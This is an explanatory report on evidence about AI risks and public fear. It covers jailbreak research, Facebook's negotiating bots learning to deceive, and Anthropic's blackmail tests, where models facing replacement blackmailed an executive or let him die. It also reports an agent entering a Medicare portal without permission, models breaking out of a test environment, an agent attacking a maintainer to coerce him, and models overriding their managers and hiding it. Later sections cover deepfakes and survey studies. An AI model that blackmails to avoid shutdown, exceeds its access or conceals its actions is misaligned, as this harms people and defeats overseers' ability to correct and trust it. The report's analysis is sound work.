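To show that a jailbreak leads to serious harm, someone would have to check that the answer is correct, that it gives people more than they could easily find elsewhere, and that a person with bad intentions could act on it. Reports of successful jailbreaks often don't establish all of this. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may agree to a harmful request and then give a wrong answer, and that human raters disagree about what counts as harmful. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge the answers, but these models are often only slightly more accurate than guessing.

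A jailbreak is poor evidence that a model has bad aims, because the user supplies the aim and the model complies. Better evidence would be a model that did harm nobody had requested, in many situations, even though it recognised the harm and had acceptable alternatives. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "harmful compliance", in which a model carries out a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", in which it acts on a motive of its own against its instructions. The two problems need different safeguards.

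Whether anyone is in control depends on what happens after a failure. A developer may notice it, block it, suspend the user or withdraw the model, although nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A long series of jailbreaks is better evidence of weak control than a single one. Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, wrote in a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts that people have broken every available system in some way, and that patching one attack does not repair the underlying weakness. This supports the claim that developers cannot guarantee how a model will behave, but it does not mean that they have no control.

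Risk researchers would say a jailbreak has high signal value, like a small accident at a nuclear plant. Other AI failures do too, including some in which nobody was trying to defeat a safeguard.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper on teaching chatbots to bargain. They collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls, each with a private list of what the items were worth. They trained a model to imitate these conversations, then let it practise against another copy to win more points. One sentence in the paper reports that the copies drifted away from human language when both learned at the same time, and that the researchers therefore kept one copy fixed.

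At the end of July the drift became international news. *The Sun* asked "Are machines taking over?", and the Australian channel Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* reported that Facebook had shut the system down after it began talking to itself in a made-up language. Much of this language was the phrase "to me" repeated.

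The researchers had only changed their experiment. Mike Lewis said "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", The Independent reported. His co-author Dhruv Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" for confusing a change of settings with shutting down the AI, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017). The episode supports none of the three claims. The chatbots could only divide imaginary hats, their goal was to score points, and the researchers altered them easily.

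*The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017), a BBC article reposted by the Ghanaian radio station Citi 97.3 FM, judged that the reporting on Facebook's experiment "says more about cultural fears" than about the facts. It suggested that a public quarrel between Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk over the dangers of AI had revived a story that was already several weeks old. If so, the experiment gave newspapers a reason to write about a fear that already existed.

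The alarmed headlines were about the invented language, but another result in the paper was more relevant to concerns about bad aims. Some chatbots feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could later give it up in exchange for something more valuable. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, told The Register that corporate laboratories shared the blame for the alarm with journalists because they promoted their results aggressively. Editors at the newspaper The Hindu, however, dropped the story after they looked for the primary source and found that their news agency was repeating another outlet's report.

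### Bing's chatbot, 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of testers a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for two hours, and the newspaper put the exchange on its front page. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) reported that the chatbot said it wanted to break its rules and become human, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

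The most quoted line in the transcript came after Roose asked the chatbot what its "shadow self" was like, using the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds repressed desires. It answered that it did not think it had human emotions or anything to hide. Roose encouraged it to try anyway, and to be as unfiltered as possible. It agreed, adding "this is not the real me", and wrote that if it had a shadow self, that self would want to be free, powerful and alive. The *Times* left out this condition when it headed the transcript "I Want to Be Alive".

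This is weak evidence that the chatbot had aims, because it was answering a request to imagine dark desires. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the conversation to improvised theatre, in which performers go along with whatever their partner proposes. The declarations of love are harder to explain this way, since Roose did not ask for them and repeatedly tried to change the subject. But he did not think the chatbot was sentient, and suggested that it might have been drawing on science fiction. He also told readers that it could talk about hacking computers but could not do it.

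The evidence about control is mixed. Microsoft's chief technology officer did not know why the chatbot had behaved this way. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, acknowledged that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Within days, the company restricted the behaviour by limiting users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Yet Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that the chatbot had rattled users months before the launch. That history was a better argument that companies were releasing products too early than the chatbot's stated wish to be alive.

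Roose's own conclusion was also more modest than the headline. He feared that such systems would learn to influence people and perhaps persuade some of them to do harm, which a chatbot could do without having desires. His evidence was one conversation, but it disturbed him so much that he had trouble sleeping, even though he knew how the technology worked.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests, 2025

Anthropic designed its blackmail tests to find out whether a model would do harm that nobody had asked for. It first reported blackmail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and in June it published a study of 16 models from several companies. In the main experiment, Anthropic gave each model control of the email at a fictional firm and told it to promote American interests. The model read that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having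 an affair.

The researchers closed off the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. They had also revised the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They ran each model 100 times and then varied the conditions.

| Model | Blackmail when the model faced replacement and a conflict over goals | Blackmail when it faced replacement only | Blackmail when it faced neither |
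|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |

The 96% rate therefore comes from a situation built to produce blackmail, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 more options in the earlier tests, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

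Even so, the tests are much better evidence about aims than a jailbreak is. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and when the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell only to 37%. When they asked it to decide first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it was, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the objection that the model was just playing along with a test, although, as Anthropic acknowledged, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives its behaviour. The results show that a threat or a conflict of goals could lead these models to do harm, but not that the models have a standing wish to do it, since no model blackmailed anyone when both conditions were absent.

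Reporters handled the tests better than the Facebook experiment, and most of the distortion was in headlines and opening lines. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) included the qualification "in simulations" in its title. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* omitted this from its title, but the article explained that the company was fictional and the choices limited. Fortune (2025) put the 96% in its headline and the forced choice further down. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* said in its opening sentence that the model could blackmail developers "and isn't afraid to use it", which presented a test result as a character trait.

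In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib took Anthropic's study as evidence that rogue AI was no longer mainly a matter for science fiction. He stressed that nearly every model had been willing to attempt malicious acts to survive. In the study's most extreme scenario, which Anthropic itself called extremely contrived, most of the models tested cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

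Anthropic later traced the blackmail partly to stories about evil AI on the internet, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, public fear of AI increased the hazard itself, because the models learned from fearful stories how a threatened machine behaves. Kasperson and colleagues allowed for this possibility in their amplification model, though they had protesters and lorries in mind rather than training text.

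### Agents that exceeded their limits, 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). This happened on a real government system, not in a staged test. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task at the time.

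The breach is weak evidence of serious harm or bad aims. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct effects minor, and an agent can cross a boundary because it pursues an ordinary task too persistently. But the breach is good evidence about control, because an agent entered files it had no permission to see and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays inside the government too.

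Albanese's complaint was partly about corporate power, since a foreign company had decided when his government would learn that its own system had been breached. But the hacking was more than a stand-in for that grievance, because an agent had in fact entered a system without permission, and the late disclosure was part of the same event. People who had worried before June that an agent could do this were right about that danger, whatever else they disliked about AI companies.

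Lynch and colleagues also mention an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. They interpret the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. As in the blackmail scenario, the agent tried to get its way by damaging someone's reputation, but this time the target was a real person.

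In July 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that two of its most capable models, working together, had broken out of a test environment. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency* called this an "AI jailbreak and burglary". A jailbreak normally means a person getting past a model's safeguards, but here it means a model getting past the barriers around it. The confusion matters because teaching a model to refuse dangerous questions does not keep an agent out of other people's computers. Readers who have heard both events called jailbreaks may also think that a model has partly escaped whenever someone tricks a chatbot.

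### The dispute over jailbreak research

Researchers can easily measure jailbreaks by running an attack on a standard list of harmful requests and counting how many the model answers. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 5,700 papers had cited two of the most common lists or others derived from them, but it argues that the lists represent real attackers poorly. The requests contain openly criminal wording that a real attacker would avoid, and many of them repeat one another. In one list of 520 requests, more than 45% were nearly identical to at least one other, so a model that refuses all 520 has been tested on far fewer distinct requests.

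Rando argues that jailbreak papers have become a new version of ImageNet, an image recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly better scores. A typical paper takes a known weakness, varies the attack and reports a success rate perhaps five percentage points higher. Rando sees little value in this, because researchers already know the weakness exists. He would prefer them to attack systems that their makers claim are robust, or to look for new kinds of weakness in new kinds of product.

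Schwinn and colleagues cite image recognition as a warning. Researchers spent about a decade trying to protect image classifiers from altered pictures that fool them, but later studies broke more than 50 published defences, often with existing methods. Language models are harder to test. Automated attacks still do worse than skilled people, so a model that survives them may only look safe. Companies also change their models without notice, which can make a result impossible to repeat. Some tests count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, although not every developer trained its model to avoid it.

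The two critiques lead to different advice. Rando wants researchers to look for failures nobody has seen before. Schwinn and colleagues want more researchers to work on simple problems with clear answers, such as whether an attack can make a freely available model reveal a hidden key. They acknowledge that progress on these problems may not carry over to real products, which combine a model with filters and monitoring. They consider jailbreak counts unreliable but do not object to counting itself.

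Both critiques describe a familiar academic habit of chasing better scores, and neither attributes it to public fear. They are evidence that research goals were poorly chosen, but not that headlines were the cause.

Defenders of the research also have a reasonable case. Some of Rando's colleagues told him that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough, and he largely agrees. He also accepts that commercial systems have become harder to break, though he attributes most of the improvement to the many components around the models. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results from filters that screen requests and answers, a defence that had no good equivalent in image recognition. Someone who wants to protect users today can count this as progress, even if no model is secure against every attack.

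The blackmail tests show how a failure that is easy to measure can lead to a better safeguard. Anthropic released its code for the tests, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company later changed its safety training. The Next Web (2026) reported that the blackmail rate had been zero since October 2025. But a model could pass a famous test without becoming safer elsewhere, so Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures. In one simulation, managers at an AI company had overruled a model's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Newer Claude models never hid interference in this scenario, but Claude Opus 4.6 overrode its managers in 13 of 20 runs and told them so.

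## Deepfakes, election fears and sexual abuse

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, audio clip or video of a real person. People have used deepfakes to abuse women since the technology first appeared. Early face-swapping programs trained a neural network on pictures of two people. One part of the network, the encoder, reduced any face to a compact description of its pose, expression and lighting. Two decoders, one for each person, learned to rebuild that person's face from the description. When the program passed the description of the first person's face to the second person's decoder, the second person appeared to smile or speak as the first had done. Most of these tools needed about 250 pictures of the target, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Many newer generators start from random noise and remove it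 step by step until the picture fits a written request or a photograph. Shultz (2026) writes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a study for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, that a single official portrait is now enough.

A deepfake of a politician might deceive voters, but only if enough of them see and believe it, whereas a sexual deepfake can humiliate and frighten its target even if every viewer knows it is fake.

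### Counting deepfakes

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake". It comes from a Reddit user who took the name "deepfakes" and in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses.

The best-known count, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), found 14,678 deepfake videos online in July 2019, up from 7,964 the previous December. In both counts 96% were pornographic, and all the pornographic ones showed women. Yet the report opened by warning that belief in video and audio as reliable records of reality was "no longer tenable" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *96pc of deepfakes online are pornographic in nature*, 2019). Ajder and colleagues worked for Deeptrace, a company that sold software for detecting deepfakes. Such software is most useful when fakes fool people, so the company had a commercial reason to emphasise deception.

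The 96% figure is old and covers only videos that Deeptrace could find on the open web. Two newer studies counted politicians linked to deepfake pornography. In September 2026 Shultz reported on a search for 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. It linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. A month later Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the parliament's female members.

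"Linked" covers three kinds of case here, and a member could fall into more than one. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time. For 22 members, a website had placed their biography or portrait beside a link to a "nudifier", an app that makes a clothed person look naked. For 37, the search engine listed a page whose contents might have disappeared or never existed. The one-in-six figure therefore overstates how many women had fake images on these sites. But the eight confirmed cases are probably an undercount, because the search could not reach private messages or images that people make on their own computers.

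The leading nudifier sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

### The 2024 elections

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people voted, as Calvet-Bademunt recalls in a later review for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe short-term global risk.

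That same month, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for a dollar. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nothing similar followed in that campaign.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who distrust extinction probabilities, examined every case in a database that *WIRED* had compiled from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For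 the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In India, someone had simply cut the word "not" from a speech in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said his opponent would not win.

A few hundred dollars is still much more than the magician's one dollar. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the main obstacle has always been getting people to see and believe a fake, not the price of making one. They also acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, started a few months earlier, has 133 entries.

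Other researchers worked from larger samples, which Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, bring together.

| What researchers examined | How much of it involved AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | Fewer than two dozen messages, about 1% |
| Known misinformation about the US election | About 6% |
| 1,695 claims checked by one international fact-checking organisation | 1.35% |
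| Content checked by fact-checkers in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
| The British general election | 16 viral cases |
| The EU and French elections | 11 viral cases in total |

The British, EU and French figures come from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. TechInformed reported that by May 2024 the institute had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it often already agreed with it.

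Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had predicted much of this in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that falsehoods were already free and plentiful online, yet the average user saw very few of them. Most of the audience was a small, committed group who sought them out, so more supply would mostly compete for the same people's attention. Better quality would make little difference either, since most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. To shift the balance towards misleading content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased that of reliable content. They warned that most of their evidence came from rich democracies. They made the argument before the 2024 elections, so the results are a fair test of it, and it held up much better than the comparison to the atomic bomb.

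These counts measure how common AI fakes were, but one well-timed fake could matter more than many others. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which the pro-European candidate appeared to plan electoral fraud. He lost, but Slovak voters also had long-standing sympathies and grievances that favoured the winner, and nobody can separate the recording's effect from theirs. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out large effects on elections but not subtle ones.

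The warnings may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the view that cost and distribution explain the scarcity of deceptive deepfakes. It finds that political consultants and influencers make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If so, laws and public suspicion help explain the quiet year, and politicians who become complacent because of it could bring the danger back.

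Deception may also work better outside elections. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence when people have little other information, as they do in the first hours after an attack. The Turing Institute now warns that people increasingly use AI after terrorist attacks and other crises to spread falsehoods and incite violence (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

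### An older fear about truth

Kapoor and Narayanan think alarm about AI can be comforting, because it turns a broad worry about public information into one problem with one solution. Their argument comes close to describing election deepfakes as a proxy. They think the more important causes are political polarisation, distrust of the media and the collapse of newspapers' income, which a ban on deepfakes would not fix.

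They have some historical support. In 1912, after photographers had learned to retouch pictures, the US Senate considered a bill to criminalize editing a photograph without the subject's consent. People voiced similar fears about deepfakes before the 2020 American election, and about new language models in 2019 and 2023. In a 2019 survey, Americans were more likely to call made-up news a critical problem than climate change, racism or illegal immigration. Deeptrace found fewer than 600 non-pornographic deepfakes that year, so few people can have formed that opinion by watching them.

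But someone could have feared election deepfakes without any broader worry about truth. Convincing fakes were becoming cheap to make and people tend to believe what they see, so it seemed that more voters would be deceived. If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right, people who reasoned this way wrongly assumed that a shortage of good fakes had been limiting deception. Psychologists have also found that people consider others more gullible than themselves, which would make almost any new form of persuasion look dangerous.

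Many experts also changed their minds. After the elections, all the members of one expert group admitted that they had expected AI to play a bigger role. *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) reports that the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders concluded that the feared "death of truth" had not arrived. News stories that mentioned AI, elections and threats together had become less common by May 2025, although this would have happened anyway once the voting was over. The experts seem to have feared deepfakes themselves, as many biologists had feared escaped microbes, and they became less worried as the evidence came in. The broader fear about truth probably made the public more receptive to their warnings. None of the researchers cited here asked voters whether they worried more about deepfakes themselves or about truth in general.

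### Real footage dismissed as fake

If anyone can fake a video, a politician can claim that a real one is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such claims the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments testing for this benefit with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement that dismissed the story as false, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming political opponents.

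Both kinds of denial worked against written reports. In the first experiment, they reduced the share of people who said they would not support the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Denials also gained politicians more support than silence or an apology did. They mostly failed against video. Neither kind helped in February 2021, but blaming opponents produced a modest gain when Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, which might explain the change. But the repeat also came just after an election, when people may have been more partisan.

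The lie therefore worked best against written reports, which people have always been able to invent without deepfakes. It also generally did not reduce participants' trust in the media. These results are reassuring about 2022, but convincing fake video has since become much easier to make. If people come to think that a video is as easy to invent as a written report, denials may work equally well against both. Worryingly, participants in a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe found all kinds of media less credible after seeing deepfakes, even though the researchers had told them that the content was fake.

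In some cases, fear of deepfakes has done some of the damage that people expected from the deepfakes themselves. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily told an event at Harvard's Ash Center that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem". Suspicion that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed military coup. In 2024 a claim that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a crowd went viral, although thousands of people had seen the crowd in person. Atlantic Council (2024) notes the irony that this followed months of public warnings about AI fakes. During the British election, people accused a parliamentary candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell partly blames exaggerated talk about AI for a climate in which such theories thrive.

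Fraud is the clearest evidence that deepfakes can deceive. The engineering firm Arup confirmed in 2024 that an employee in Hong Kong had paid about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The sceptics' main argument does not apply to fraud, because people can fall for scams they did not seek out. Kapoor and Narayanan found four scam videos among their 78 cases but treated them as a separate problem, and they accept that better fakes could make scams more convincing.

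### Detectors and labels

People who feared deception mostly wanted ways to tell real footage from fake. In 2019, after a fake video showed Mark Zuckerberg gloating about his power over Facebook's users, the company announced a $10 million contest to automate detection, according to *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*. A detector is usually a program trained on thousands of real and fake videos to detect small traces of manipulation, such as a blurred edge around a face. It can do well on familiar fakes but fail on those from a new program for making fakes, which may leave different traces. When the contest ended in 2020, Facebook reported that the winning detector was right about 65% of the time on new videos, where guessing would have been right about half the time.

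Labelling means having the software mark its own output. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required companies whose image, video and text generators were on the market before August to add a mark that other software can read. Stockwell wants British law to require campaign advertisements to carry a record of who edited them and how. These measures may help voters and journalists, as long as the people making the fakes use tools that comply.

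Detectors and labels do much less for victims of sexual deepfakes. A detector might help a platform find such images, or help a woman prove to her employer that a video is fake. But many viewers already know it is fake, and labeling it does not remove it.

### Removal duties and bans

The 2025 US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour rule. The EU's general rules for platforms and personal data set no fixed deadline.

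Shultz and colleagues object that such laws help only after someone has made the image and the victim has found it. Much of the material is also on small foreign sites that regulators struggle to reach. Google still listed 47 records from one large site more than a month after the authorities seized it. Shultz also found that parliamentarians in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed than those elsewhere, and blames poor enforcement. That may be right, but some of the laws, such as Italy's, which dates from October 2025, are too new to have prevented images made years earlier.

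A scandal in early 2026 showed the limits of removal. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Victims could not report images that quickly, and regulators could easily identify the large company that owned the tool.

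From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mark AI-generated output is €15 million or 3%.

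On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still online. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest sites were accessible in at least two EU countries. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge any law, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudifiers from spreading through their services. But the ban will be hard to enforce against people who run freely available models on their own computers.

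### Whether election fear helped the victims

Simon, Altay and Mercier warned in 2023 that speculative alarm about democracy could overshadow deepfake pornography made without consent. The abuse began in 2017 and Deeptrace measured it in 2019, but the United States didn't pass a federal law against it until 2025. The delay seems to support their warning, though election fear is only one possible reason for it. American law has long protected platforms from liability for what their users post, and any ban on images raises questions about free speech. Nobody has shown that legislators would have acted sooner if they had worried less about elections.

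Some evidence suggests that the two causes helped each other. California passed two deepfake laws together in October 2019 (Tech Brew, 2019). One let people sue over pornographic deepfakes of themselves, and the other banned deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a federal bill against deceptive election deepfakes in 2023 and later co-sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Her election bill had not passed when the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. But victims did not always need such an alliance, because Virginia had already extended its law on nonconsensual pornography to cover deepfakes.

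Legislators passed the strongest protections after the predicted election disaster had failed to happen, and those laws deal directly with sexual abuse. This counts against the idea that legislators helped victims mainly because they feared for elections. Election fear probably had more influence on what companies and researchers built than on legislation, since detectors and labels address deception but not most of the sexual harm.

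The two harms also partly overlapped. Deepfake pornography targeted female politicians during the 2024 British campaign, and many of them said it distressed them. Stockwell thinks further cases could make women less willing to stand for office. Counts of misleading election content would not capture this effect, because it can occur even if no voter believes the video.

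## What surveys, experiments and data-centre disputes show about stand-in fears

Someone who fears that AI will wipe out humanity may also fear losing a job to it. Surveys show how often the same people hold both fears, and experiments can show whether raising one changes the other. Disputes over data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, show what people do when they get a chance to block one.

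### What different fears have in common

Psychologists often analyse such surveys with a model that splits each answer into two parts:

answer = loading × general unease + a part specific to that risk

General unease is whatever leads a person to give gloomy answers to many different questions about AI. The loading measures how strongly one answer depends on that unease. The specific part covers everything else that affects the answer, including carelessness.

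Researchers usually standardise the answers to each question first, rescaling them to have a variance of 1. (Variance measures how much people's answers differ.) The square of a question's loading is then the share of the variance that comes from general unease. If a question about extinction has a loading of 0.8, general unease accounts for 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the variance, and the other 36% is specific to the question. General unease is the only thing that connects the questions in this model, so if a question about jobs has a loading of 0.7, the predicted correlation between the two answers is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

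A correlation of 0.56 cannot show which fear stands in for the other, because it is the same in both directions. General unease may increase both worry about work and fear of extinction. Worry about work might also make people more likely to believe in extinction, or the reverse. Some of the correlation may arise because some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire. "General unease" is also only a name for what the answers share, which could be a reasoned judgement rather than a vague mood. For example, someone who has concluded that AI companies are careless has a good reason to rate every danger higher.

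Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, fitted a model of this kind to answers that 304 British adults gave in 2021. It had one factor for positive attitudes and another for negative ones. The loadings of the eight negative statements follow.

| Statement | Loading | Variance shared with the negative factor |
|---|---|---|
| I find AI sinister | 0.85 | 72% |
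| Thinking about future uses of AI makes me shiver | 0.81 | 65% |
| AI is dangerous | 0.71 | 51% |
| AI might take control of people | 0.59 | 35% |
| People like me will suffer if AI spreads | 0.57 | 33% |
| AI is a tool for spying on people | 0.48 | 23% |
| Organisations use AI unethically | 0.41 | 17% |
| AI systems make many errors | 0.31 | 10% |

Statements about feelings have the highest loadings, and the plainest factual claim, about errors, has the lowest. The fear that AI might take control of people is in between. General unease accounts for about a third of the variance in that answer, and the rest comes from other influences and random error. In another study, Schepman and Rodway found that people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes to AI overall. This fits the idea that suspicion of companies contributes to many separate worries, but it is also only a correlation.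 The answers in the table date from before ChatGPT came out, when most people had much less experience of AI.

Researchers disagree about how many kinds of AI fear there are. *Who Fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that 37 fears, including job loss, inequality and the loss of human autonomy, formed a single dimension among 303 participants. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, found nine dimensions among 1,151 adults. The difference comes partly from the questionnaires. Researchers who ask six questions about jobs and three about machines turning on people will probably find a separate dimension for each topic, because people answer similar questions similarly.

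Uğur and Dursun's dimensions were still related. Fear of losing work to AI and fear of a machine revolt correlated at 0.42, which means that they shared about 17% of their variance. (Some figures in the paper do not fit together. One test result implies 20 questions where the survey had 63, so the exact correlation deserves some caution.)

Two other surveys suggest links of similar strength. In *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, about 1,050 people rated whether they feared AI, whether it would destroy humankind and whether it would cause many job losses. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) covers eight concerns among Americans, from a robot doctor to telephone scams. Both papers report a standard measure of how consistently people answered, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of answers. People who worry about one danger from AI therefore tend to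 worry about others, but many worry about one and not another.

Stronger correlations can mislead. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.80 between how risky people considered 71 possible features and effects of AI and how positively they felt about them. This correlation was calculated across topics rather than across people, so it means that people dislike the developments they consider risky. That would be true even if nobody felt general unease about AI.

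### An experiment with extinction headlines

In an experiment, researchers can change one belief and see whether another changes as a result, which a correlation cannot show. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

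Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through an online platform and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

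Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The P-values here are adjusted because the study tested many outcomes at once.

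| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
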